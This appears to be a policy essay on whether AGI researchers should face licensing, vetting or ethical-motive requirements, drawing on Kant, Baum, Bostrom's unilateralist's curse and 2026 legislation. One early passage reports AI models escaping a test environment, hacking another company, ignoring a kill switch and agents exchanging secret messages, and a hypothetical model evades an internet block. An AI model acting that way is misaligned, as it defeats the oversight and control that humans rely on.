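# Should ethical motivation be a condition for working on AGI? Oaths, licences, vetting and review for AI researchers

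## What could be required of an AGI researcher, and who decides now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. A few large companies are trying to build it, and the heads of several of them say it could do enormous harm. Other dangerous jobs come with conditions. Surgeons need a licence, and soldiers who handle nuclear weapons go through special screening. Some people think AGI researchers should also have to meet conditions, and that these should include ethical motivation as well as skill. A researcher has ethical motivation if she does the work at least partly out of concern for the people it may affect. The debate covers oaths, codes of ethics, individual licences, security vetting and outside review of research projects, though most of these test something other than a person's motives.

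Definitions of AGI vary. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). There is no agreed test for whether he is right. "Superintelligence" is defined just as loosely. It usually means AI well beyond human ability, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own bill, applies it to systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what other people mean by AGI. The exact line matters little for deciding who may do the work, because the same staff work on both sides of it.

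Those buildings belong to frontier laboratories, the organisations that develop the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual American examples. Anthropic has suggested a legal version of the idea for a federal safety law. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, its rules would cover only developers of very large models, and among those only the ones with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. ("Researcher", in what follows, includes the engineers who train and test the models.)

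AI developers themselves say they may lose control of what they make. Anthropic's draft share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist shutdown, according to an opinion article at Common Dreams, which takes the quotations from Reuters. The prospectus is weak evidence, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. That motive less easily explains the estimate given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Not everyone outside the laboratories agrees. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, calls his own estimate of a catastrophe "on the low side". Some loss of control has already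 happened on a small scale. In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch until people stopped it by hand, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* recounts. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and exchanged secret messages in July.

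### Four conditions and one engineer

People who say that AGI researchers should be "responsible" can mean at least four different things, and they often run them together:

- a competence condition, under which a researcher must have the knowledge and skill to do the work safely;
- a conduct condition, under which she must follow stated rules, whatever her reason for following them;
- a trustworthiness condition, under which a person with sensitive access must be unlikely to steal, leak or sabotage;
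- a motive condition, under which she must be doing the work at least partly out of concern for the people it may affect, so that this concern changes what she does.

The last few words of the motive condition exclude a warm feeling about humanity that never alters a decision.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four differ. An engineer at a frontier laboratory is overseeing a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. Her managers have promised the model to a customer by nine the next morning. At eleven at night she sees that it has failed an internal safety check, having got round a block on its internet access in 4 of 200 trials. Nobody else has looked at the result. She could run a shorter version of the check, with only 50 trials, and finish by midnight.

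Competence here mostly means knowing how to interpret test results. If the model gets round the block 2% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 new trials is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%, even if nothing has been fixed. A competent engineer understands this, and also knows how to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the check, and how to halt the run without destroying the evidence. She may have learned all of this for the salary rather than from any ethical motive.

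Suppose the laboratory's rule for such nights is to record every failed check, call the head of safety, and hold the model until that person signs it off. She meets the conduct condition if she does those things, whatever her motive. She may be worried about the people at the other end of the internet connection, or she may know that the computer has logged the failure and that somebody will find her name in the log if something goes wrong in March.

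The trustworthiness condition has little to do with her problem. It requires her not to copy the model and sell it, damage it, or send the test result to a newspaper. Fear of prosecution, or a large holding of the company's shares, could keep her from doing any of these. But she could hide the failed check and still be, as trustworthiness is usually understood, the loyal and discreet employee the vetting officers approved. An engineer who cared a great deal might fail the condition if her manager ignored her and she went to a journalist.

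If the reporting rule is a good one, an engineer's motive may make no visible difference, because the careerist and the conscientious engineer both make the same telephone call at the same hour. Motive matters when the rule doesn't require a report, or when reporting doesn't resolve the problem. If the duty to report begins at a failure rate of 5% and the careerist finds a rate of 2%, she can go home without reporting it. If she does call, and the head of safety, half asleep, tells her to note the problem and ship, she has followed the procedure and can stop there. An engineer who meets the motive condition would at least be inclined to press the point, at some cost to herself, because the problem that worried her hasn't changed.

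A purely selfish engineer could satisfy the competence, conduct and trustworthiness conditions, but she could only pretend to satisfy the motive condition, since she fails it by definition. Mixed motives are fine, so an engineer who also wants the bonus can still satisfy it. The other three conditions appeal strongly to anyone who has to write and enforce requirements, because they work on selfish people too. Their drawback is that they leave the 2% case uncovered until somebody thinks of it and writes another rule.

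Engineers also aren't in charge of what they build. In the law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) blames AI's harms on engineers who lack the knowledge to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. The first problem is a lack of competence, but neither more skill nor better motives would remove the employer's instructions in the second. Sharma's remedy is to make AI engineering a licensed profession with its own technical and ethical standards. An article at Lawfare explains why that might help an engineer whose company wants her to build more or faster than the standards allow. She can answer that shipping the model would put her licence at risk. Sharma hopes to turn an engineer's "desire to do good" into a professional culture, which assumes that many engineers already have that desire. But the protection a licence offers rests on a condition about conduct,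 and it would serve a selfish engineer equally well, since she too would want to keep her licence.

### Who decides in late 2026

For now, frontier laboratories can hire whom they like to work on AGI, within ordinary employment law. They may ask about a candidate's values at interview or ignore them. The new laws on frontier AI mainly regulate companies and their models.

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules, describes the state laws. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower but the most relevant to individual engineers, because it covers channels for reporting risks inside a company and protection for whistleblowers. It protects engineers once they are in the job but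 does not affect whether they may take it. Export controls do restrict some individuals, but on grounds of nationality, since they apply to foreign staff who would see controlled technology.

At the federal level, the main document is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order as creating no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This clause covers only what the order itself creates, so Congress could still pass a licensing law, and some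 press accounts overstate the clause by calling it a ban on licensing.

In practice, the government has also gone beyond the order's voluntary terms. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new Senate bill requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company may therefore need the government's consent in some cases, but none of this gives the government a say in which engineers the company employs.

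The promises to stop also come from companies. Sanders's office lists three, each applying if the company's technology outran its safeguards: Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would pause. In September six chief executives signed an accord with Trump on internal and external audits, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary. An engineer at one of these firms who thinks work should stop can cite her employer's promise, but she has not made one herself.

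Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason for the rules to focus on companies. Few firms build frontier systems, so the state can keep track of them without first growing much. Ball prefers regulating firms to regulating models because developers alter their models almost weekly, and because older legal thresholds missed a generation of "reasoning" models that were plainly at the frontier. The same argument seems to count against starting with individuals, who far outnumber firms and change employers.

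None of the American measures that Tam describes requires individual researchers to hold a licence or pass an ethics test. Sharma's licence is a proposal. In Britain, a commentator in the Law Gazette asks why AI systems may diagnose cancers and help to identify criminals when the people who design them answer to no professional regulator. Writers in both countries thus treat AI engineers as not yet licensed, which is decent evidence about the United States and Britain but poor evidence about anywhere else. The European Union, its member states and China have their own rules on AI and on the professions, and each would need to be checked before concluding with confidence that no such requirement exists anywhere.

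American law could change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. However, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill must get past a president who favours light regulation and can veto it. The pending federal proposal closest to a rule about who may work on AI is a penalty in the bill to ban superintelligence. Some offenders could be excluded from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The penalty would exclude people for their conduct, whatever their motives.

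### Who may build AGI?

Any requirement on researchers assumes some answer to the larger question of who may build AGI. There are roughly five answers, and a country could combine some of them, for instance by licensing firms and vetting their staff.

- Anyone may build it. The law steps in when somebody uses AI to do harm. Lorica comes near to this: his default is to apply existing law to AI in each industry, and he doubts that lawmakers can define the "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving the process that makes better AI) that some of them want to pause. For the moment "anyone" means anyone with an enormous budget. That may not last, since Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year.

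- Vetted people may build it. The employer or the state investigates each person before granting access. This is the trustworthiness condition made into a gate, and investigators could in principle add questions about motive.

- Licensed people may build it. Sharma would require a licence of engineers who build commercial AI products. On that wording a model that a laboratory trains for its own research, and never sells, might fall outside the scheme, which is awkward if the worst accidents happen before release. A licensing board would examine competence and punish bad conduct, and would have to decide whether to look into motives as well.

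- Licensed firms may build it. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants separate licences for developers, for large computing providers and for some applications. The article at Common Dreams would make a federal licence the price of selling shares to the public. Ball's version is gentler: firms could choose to seek certification from private bodies, and would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse in return. Under any of these the engineer's motives remain her employer's business, as they are today.

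- Nobody may build it. This is the answer of the Sanders and Casar bill for superintelligence, and if "match or exceed" in their summary means what it seems to mean, for AGI too. (For advanced systems short of that line the bill works as a permit system for laboratories, as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it.) A ban of this kind makes no exception for good intentions. The most conscientious engineer in the world would be breaking the law along with everyone else.

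## The argument for requiring ethical motives

Employers and regulators can see what people do far more easily than why they do it, so anyone who wants a motive condition has to explain what it would add to good behaviour. Immanuel Kant gave the standard illustration in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for cheating would ruin him. His customers get honest prices, but Kant thought this honesty had no moral worth, since the shopkeeper was acting out of self-interest.

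For AI, the moral worth of a researcher's motives matters less than how she will behave. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it pays behaves exactly like one who cares about his customers, as long as honesty pays. To tell them apart, you would need a customer they could cheat without consequences, such as one who can't count, is leaving town that evening and knows nobody in the street. This suggests testing a researcher's ethical motivation by removing the rewards for care and the penalties for carelessness, and seeing whether she is still careful. But a perfectionist would also pass this test, because she takes pride in her work and would check a chess program as thoroughly as a model that could help somebody make a virus. A second test therefore has to keep the rewards fixed and vary the danger to outsiders. A researcher who is concerned about them will take more care when the danger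 is greater.

Kant's own standard was stricter, since he also denied moral worth to people who help others because they enjoy it, and wanted them to act from duty. An AI laboratory need not be so strict. A researcher who would hate to hurt anyone counts as ethically motivated, even without a theory of duty, provided the feeling changes what she does.

A researcher can have good motives and do bad work, or do good work without good motives. Helen, a hypothetical researcher, works on AGI for the money. Her bonus depends on clean audits, so she reruns doubtful tests, writes everything down and has never skipped a check. Her colleague Martin took a pay cut because he believes AGI will cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. He thinks more people will die with every month of delay, so he cut a two-week containment test to three days. Most people would rather have Helen in charge of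 the test, even though Martin is the one with the ethical motivation.

Ethical motivation therefore can't replace competence or following the rules. If it is worth requiring, it must add something in a researcher who already has both. The difference might show in what Helen would do in a month when nobody was auditing.

### How much to ask of a motive

A minimal motive condition would require only that researchers have a real concern not to harm people outside the laboratory. A more demanding one would require them to accept a particular moral doctrine, such as that the interests of people born in a thousand years count as much as ours, or that a good outcome is whatever produces the most happiness.

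Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, takes a position close to the minimal version in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He divides AI researchers into "intellectualists", who would develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who would develop it for its effects on society. He would like more societalists, but accepts that they will always disagree about which effects matter most. Some worry about racial bias in the software that courts use to assess defendants, and others about machines that might kill everyone decades from now. Baum points out that both groups can start from the principle that all lives count equally, and disagree because one extends it to the enormous number of people who haven't been born. A laboratory that required either view would turn away conscientious people who held the other.

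The word "beneficial" has the same problem. The first of the 23 Asilomar Principles for AI makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research. In interviews for Conn (2017), *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Patrick Lin broadly supported the goal but objected that the word means different things to different people, and that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word for roughly the same reason, because anyone who uses it has to say who benefits. That makes it useful in a discussion, but an interviewer deciding whether to accept a candidate needs to know beforehand who is meant to benefit.

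Researchers who agree about the danger of AGI can still disagree about who should control it. In academic writing on AGI ethics up to about 2019, technical authors (computer scientists, engineers, physicists) and philosophical ones (with some theologians and anthropologists) both treated the possible destruction of humanity as the central problem. With exceptions on both sides, the technical authors tended to want more authority for experts like themselves, because they thought the public didn't understand the technology and politicians thought only as far as the next election. The philosophical authors leaned towards democratic control, and some doubted that anybody could be an expert on a machine that did not yet exist. If engineers wrote a demanding test of motives, they could easily mistake agreement with their own views on government for good character.

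The minimal version avoids most of this, but it excludes few people because hardly anyone wants to hurt strangers, and Martin certainly doesn't. It would be useful for separating people who care enough about strangers to make sacrifices for them from people who merely care.

### The argument and its weak points

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. It needs roughly these steps:

1. Researchers make choices that affect safety and that nobody else sees.
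2. Nobody can write rules in advance for all of those choices.
3. Some of the resulting errors are permanent, and no payment makes up for them.
4. So the safety of AGI depends partly on what researchers want.
5. Laboratories can select people who want the right things.

If all of this is true, laboratories should select for motive, and perhaps the law should make them do it.

Most of the unseen choices are small. A researcher decides which 200 prompts to try on a model, when she has looked hard enough, and whether an odd result goes in the summary or in an appendix. Suppose a shortcut in one of these choices is worth *G* to someone like Helen, auditors will discover it with probability *p*, and discovery would cost her *F*. If she cares only about herself, and values a gamble at its average payoff, she will avoid the shortcut only when *pF* is at least *G*. With a bonus of $20,000 at stake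 and a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty has to be at least $2 million, which is more than many engineers could pay. If she also cares about outsiders, and would sacrifice *c* to spare them the risk, she avoids the shortcut when *pF* + *c* is at least *G*. In these terms, a researcher is ethically motivated if her *c* is large enough to change some of her decisions.

The same arithmetic suggests an alternative, which is to raise *p*. Work at a frontier laboratory is unusually easy to monitor, since computers can record every command and managers can require a second engineer to approve each important step. This is a good objection, and monitoring would probably expose most of the choices that nobody sees today. It is less effective at catching omissions. The engineer who found a failure in 4 of 200 trials left a record of it, but if a colleague suspected that the model would fail and so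 chose a gentler check, the record would show only that the model passed. To catch him, a reviewer would have to think of the harsher check and run it, and she may also have a bonus at stake. Outside reviewers would have less reason to ignore a problem, but they would also know less about the project. The premise therefore holds for fewer choices as monitoring improves, and the case for requiring ethical motives is strongest at laboratories that monitor their staff least.

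Lawyers answer the claim that nobody can write enough rules by proposing broad standards. Drivers, for example, have to take reasonable care even in situations that no traffic code describes. Baum cites the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses's suggestion that policy for fast-changing technologies should use general wording. His example is an instruction to choose whichever AI design is more beneficial to society, which would still apply after the technology had changed completely. It would cover the engineer's 2% failure rate without anybody having to foresee it. But the engineer has to interpret the standard herself at eleven at night. If she cares only about her job, she will choose the most convenient reading that she could later defend. A court might correct her afterwards, which is good enough for most products because the threat of a lawsuit makes the next engineer more careful.

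Punishing errors afterwards isn't good enough if the first one is a catastrophe. No fine would match the loss, and in the extreme case nobody would be alive to enforce it. One reply is that such an error is unlikely, and people who share Lorica's low estimate of the chance of catastrophe can fairly say that AGI researchers make mostly ordinary, correctable mistakes. But the argument needs only some errors to be permanent, and a developer who has published a model for anyone to copy can't recall every copy. A more difficult objection is that if one person's decision could be disastrous, it shouldn't be left to one person. Two people could be required to agree, or the law could forbid the project. This seems right for any decision that people can identify as dangerous beforehand, and it is a better protection than relying on the decision-maker's motives. However, it doesn't cover decisions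 that nobody recognises as dangerous until afterwards.

Economists and game theorists tend to dispute the next step in the argument, that researchers' motives matter because their choices go unseen. They doubt that motives can do much against competition, since a well-meaning laboratory that slows down could lose to one that doesn't. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled technology races in which the winner gains far more than everyone else, which tempts competitors to neglect safety. In their model, punishing unsafe developers could slow them down, but it could also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding safe developers kept choices safe while speeding up the work. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) also treats ethical development as a social dilemma,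 in which each developer gains by leaving restraint to others. It cites a count of 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them published since 2016, and investigates when such principles could be expected to work.

These models give strong reason not to rely on goodwill, but they are weak evidence that goodwill has no effect. Evolutionary models generally assume that strategies spread when they benefit those who use them, which leaves little room for somebody who keeps doing something that doesn't benefit them. Han and colleagues also observe that belief in a race can lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real, so what the people involved think matters a good deal. Somebody also has to want the rewards and punishments before they can be set up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that actors who value certain norms for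 their own sake may want others to be rewarded for complying, or may set up incentives to bind themselves. A company with no such people would have less reason to ask for rules that cost it money.

This step has a simpler gap, which Martin illustrates. The safety of AGI may depend on researchers' motives without improving when those motives are good. Baum's case for societalist norms openly assumes that researchers' efforts to help society tend to be productive rather than counterproductive. He presents this assumption as reasonable but gives no evidence for it. It probably is reasonable on average, but when one person is running the test, that person's well-meant efforts could still be counterproductive.

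The remaining claim is that laboratories can select for good motives. Candidates have good reason to fake them, and whether an interviewer could tell is a hard empirical question. Even successful selection could do damage, because people who choose colleagues with the same values may end up with colleagues who make the same mistakes. In a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found close networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises a similar worry that people could use any culture of beneficial AI to preserve rigid or biased norms and keep out diversity and creativity. The best answer is to select only for the minimal motive. People can share a concern for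 strangers and still disagree about nearly everything else, including whether a particular model is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also proposes publishing the research and its tests, so that outsiders can challenge an overconfident group.

Even with these repairs, the argument supports preferring people with ethical motives much better than it supports requiring those motives. A laboratory that prefers conscientious candidates can still hire Helen and give her work that others can check. A law that required ethical motives would exclude her, though she is a careful engineer, because her selfishness might matter in a few decisions. So the argument is most convincing for the few posts that combine wide discretion, little supervision and the power to do permanent harm.

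### Can rules work on people who don't want them?

The argument so far is that motives can substitute for rules in cases the rules don't cover. In an earlier paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) argues that motives can also determine whether the rules work. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which impose constraints or incentives on researchers so that they pursue beneficial AI even if they don't want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want it. Banning a dangerous design or giving a tax break for a safe one is extrinsic, while changing what researchers admire in each other is intrinsic.

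An extrinsic measure can provoke a good or bad reaction in the people it applies to. Baum's example of a good reaction is the law that makes dog owners clean up after their dogs. The police hardly ever enforce it, but it generally works, presumably because most owners already think they ought to do it. His example of a bad reaction is to a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States. Some people believe a ban would lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against government repression of free speech. Similarly, a safety rule will need little enforcement if AI researchers see it as something reasonable that colleagues expect of each other, but clever researchers will look for ways around it if they see it as an insult from people who don't understand computers.

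This makes sense, but the examples come from outside AI. The flag-burning case is a prediction about a ban that America doesn't have. Baum acknowledges that there was little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and borrows from better-studied subjects such as environmental protection. An AI company also has far more to gain from breaking the rule than a dog owner does, and a billion dollars may outweigh the approval of colleagues. Baum would keep extrinsic measures but design them with the likely reaction in mind.

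His intrinsic measures include social norms, messages from people whom researchers respect, more appealing ways of framing the subject, and stigma for AI that isn't beneficial. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists more specific ideas from his work. Researchers could say publicly that they care about safe AI, and colleagues could remind them when they fail to act on it. The discomfort of this contradiction (cognitive dissonance) may lead them to believe what they said. It would also help to treat AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to assure them that safety work doesn't threaten their jobs. Car manufacturers and the military want AI that is safe to use, so researchers who want their money have a reason to provide it. This last idea looks more like an incentive than a change in values, which suggests that the line between extrinsic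 and intrinsic measures isn't very sharp.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for a new norm in similar terms. Conn reports that he compared AI researchers with civil engineers, who would never be allowed to design a bridge and leave someone else to worry about whether it stays up. The psychologist Joshua Greene told her that AI developers can't be neutral toolmakers, because if good use is always somebody else's problem, power will go to those who already have it. The bridge comparison is useful for thinking about responsibility but less helpful for motive, because civil engineers also answer to building codes and courts, and a well-designed bridge stays up whether its designer cares about the people crossing it or only wants to avoid a lawsuit.

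Baum expects such norms to last, much as norms against slavery and racism have. He thinks people who learn to care about the effects of today's AI would keep caring as the technology became more powerful. He also hopes strong norms would persuade some researchers to give up high salaries for government jobs, where they could help write better policy.

Baum wants to change researchers already in the field, while a motive condition would keep some of them out. A legal requirement to have good motives would be an extrinsic measure, so by his reasoning its success would depend on how researchers reacted to it. They might welcome it as a sign of a serious profession. But engineers who already take care could resent having to prove their good motives to an official, and those who don't care would learn to give the expected answers.

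### Organisations that have selected for motive

The most explicit plan comes from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 it hoped to host a team that would build "Friendly AI", meaning very advanced AI that is safe for humanity. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, says members would need mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. They should also be hard-working, unusually rational, trustworthy, deeply committed to reducing the risks of AI, and "robustly altruistic", since the fate of humanity might depend on them. Trustworthiness and commitment mattered because much of the team's work could become more dangerous if it leaked to people who cared less about safety, and because a hedge fund or Google might hire a member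 away, who would take her knowledge with her.

The post concedes that there might be almost no one on Earth who qualifies, so the Institute planned to develop such people itself. It would find people with mathematical ability, train them in AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic and trustworthy of those, and try them out for three months. This plan would both change people, as Baum suggests, and select them, as the motive condition requires. It also comes close to requiring the demanding kind of motive, because trainees advanced partly by coming to agree with their trainers about what mattered.

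Some readers of the post disliked the emphasis on altruism. One argued that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality, and that the Institute should prefer the more rational candidate to the more altruistic one. He would also have looked for people who strongly suspect that every idea contains a flaw, because he thought this suspicion helped people find flaws more than having something to protect did. Another reader replied that the choice depends on how much more altruistic one candidate is and how much more rational the other is. The first reader has a good point about safety work, where a person who badly wants a plan to succeed may be the last to notice that it won't. The post is first-hand evidence of what the Institute intended, but it doesn't show how well the selection would have worked.

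OpenAI's best-known statement about values concerned rival organisations, not its own recruits. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter does not define "value-aligned", so OpenAI would have had to judge its competitors' values when it stood to lose to them, which might have biased its judgement against them.

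OpenAI has since moved away from its promise to step aside. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles on 26 April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) reported that they don't mention stepping aside. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. By June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda listed five principles, including democratisation, universal prosperity and resilience (OpenAI, 2026). The old Charter was still on the company's website that month, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise or just stopped repeating it. Either way, the values a company announces give its staff little protection years later.

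Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, comes closer to a motive condition for individuals. According to Business Day (2024), its co-founder Daniel Gross said that the company spends hours checking whether candidates have "good character", and that it looks for extraordinary ability more than for credentials and experience. Gross was describing his own company to the press, so his statement shows that he wanted investors and recruits to think of character as a criterion. It doesn't establish what the company means by good character, how it checks, or whether a brilliant candidate has ever failed the check. Anthropic has a reputation for choosing people who believe in its mission, but a reputation is weaker evidence than a statement from the person doing the hiring, so the same doubts are stronger there.

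In the summer of 2025, after Meta hired several of OpenAI's leading researchers, Altman told his employees that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He wrote this in an internal message, not a hiring policy, and WIRED published it, according to Mezha.Media's *Sam Altman criticizes Meta for luring researchers*. Because he was losing staff, he had reasons to praise those who stayed. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as calling Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful". He also claimed that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and had gone far down its list.

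In the same message, Gizmodo reported, Altman said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its entire research organisation. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* took this as a sign that OpenAI was competing with money too. The missionaries could still be sincere, since people can believe in their work and also want to be paid the market rate. But Mezha.Media reports that Altman described AGI as OpenAI's main goal and Meta as distracted from it, and a researcher could be devoted to that goal, turn down a fortune to pursue it, and still give little thought to the people it might hurt. She would be a missionary in Altman's sense and, if she was motivated by the intellectual achievement, also one of Baum's intellectualists. Her refusal of Meta's money would show that she isn't a mercenary, but a laboratory couldn't infer from it whether she would run the harsher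 check.

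## Why well-motivated researchers can still cause harm

Even if laboratories had a perfect test of ethical motivation and hired only people who passed it, their staff would still misjudge what helps strangers, as Martin did when he cut short his containment test. Their mistakes can cancel out when they decide together, because the cautious balance the rash, but if each of them can act alone, the cautious can't undo what the rash have done.

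### Five laboratories and one decision

Five laboratories might each train a similar model for designing proteins and have to decide whether to publish it for anyone to copy. Publication would help medical researchers, but it would also help anyone trying to make a toxin. Even if all five laboratories care only about the common good, four might conclude that publication would do more harm than good, while the fifth disagrees and publishes. The other four could then no longer keep such a model from becoming public.

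In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people there could have released rabbits into the wild in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly expecting a few to do little harm.

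In their model, suppose the true value of publishing is −1, on a scale where 0 means that the benefits and harms are equal. Each of five laboratories estimates this value independently, with a random error that follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above 0. This happens only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a chance of about 16%. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one publishes something that all five would reject if they knew its true value. If each of *N* laboratories has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 16%, this is 82% for ten laboratories and 97% for twenty.

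The harm in this example arises because publication depends on the highest estimate. Nobody is selfish, and nobody is biased towards publication, since pessimistic errors are as likely as optimistic ones. The five estimates are correct on average, at −1, but the highest of the five averages about +0.16. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the goods were worth. The motives are already perfect, so improving them can't help, but better judgement would. If the laboratories' errors were half as large, the chance of a wrong publication would drop from 58% to 11%.

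The curse also applies when any one participant can block a good project. If the project's true value is +1 and each of five people can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58%. This is a reason against letting any worried engineer permanently stop a launch, although most people would rather suffer a needless delay than a catastrophe.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI laboratories because their researchers read the same papers and use many of the same tests. If all five laboratories made the same error, they would all publish or none would, and the chance of a wrong publication would be 16%. The true figure for a group of similar laboratories is presumably between 16% and 58%. Like-minded people tend to make the same mistakes, so they are a little less exposed to this danger. But they also benefit less from the remedies,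 most of which rely on other people to notice what they have missed.

### Three ways to act less alone

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people acting for the common good should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the curse. One way is to share evidence and reasoning beforehand. If the five laboratories averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a wrong publication would be about 1%. But sharing takes time, people often still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to spread.

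Even if a laboratory can't talk to the other four, it can consider that its choice to publish makes a difference only if they have all decided against it. Before publishing, it should therefore ask what it could infer from four refusals. Sensible bidders at auctions reason similarly when they bid less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be if projects of this kind are as often good as bad, with values that also follow a bell curve. When two agents could act, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and when four could act, only if it is above 1. If the five laboratories in the example published only on estimates above 1, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to 11%, the same improvement as halving their errors. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do such calculations, since the values in real decisions are rarely available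 as single numbers.

The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". In the example, a majority vote would go wrong only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the figure to 16%, because only one person's error would matter. If everyone made the same error, though, the vote would do no better than the tallest person. As a precedent for deferring to a group, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

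It is difficult to decide who should vote on AGI. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider votes among those who could carry out the project. They note that this leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier laboratories would be an extreme case of this bias, since people who think nobody should build AGI don't usually found companies to build it. Giving everyone affected a vote would avoid the bias, but would more or less amount to ordinary politics.

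One objection is that people who acted alone have often turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues this partly from a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that conformity might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it, whereas modern science rewards originality. AI research does seem to reward originality, though they offer no data on it. The historical argument is also weaker for a published model than for a new idea, because people can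 reject a bad idea but cannot recall the copies of a model.

### Races between teams that distrust each other

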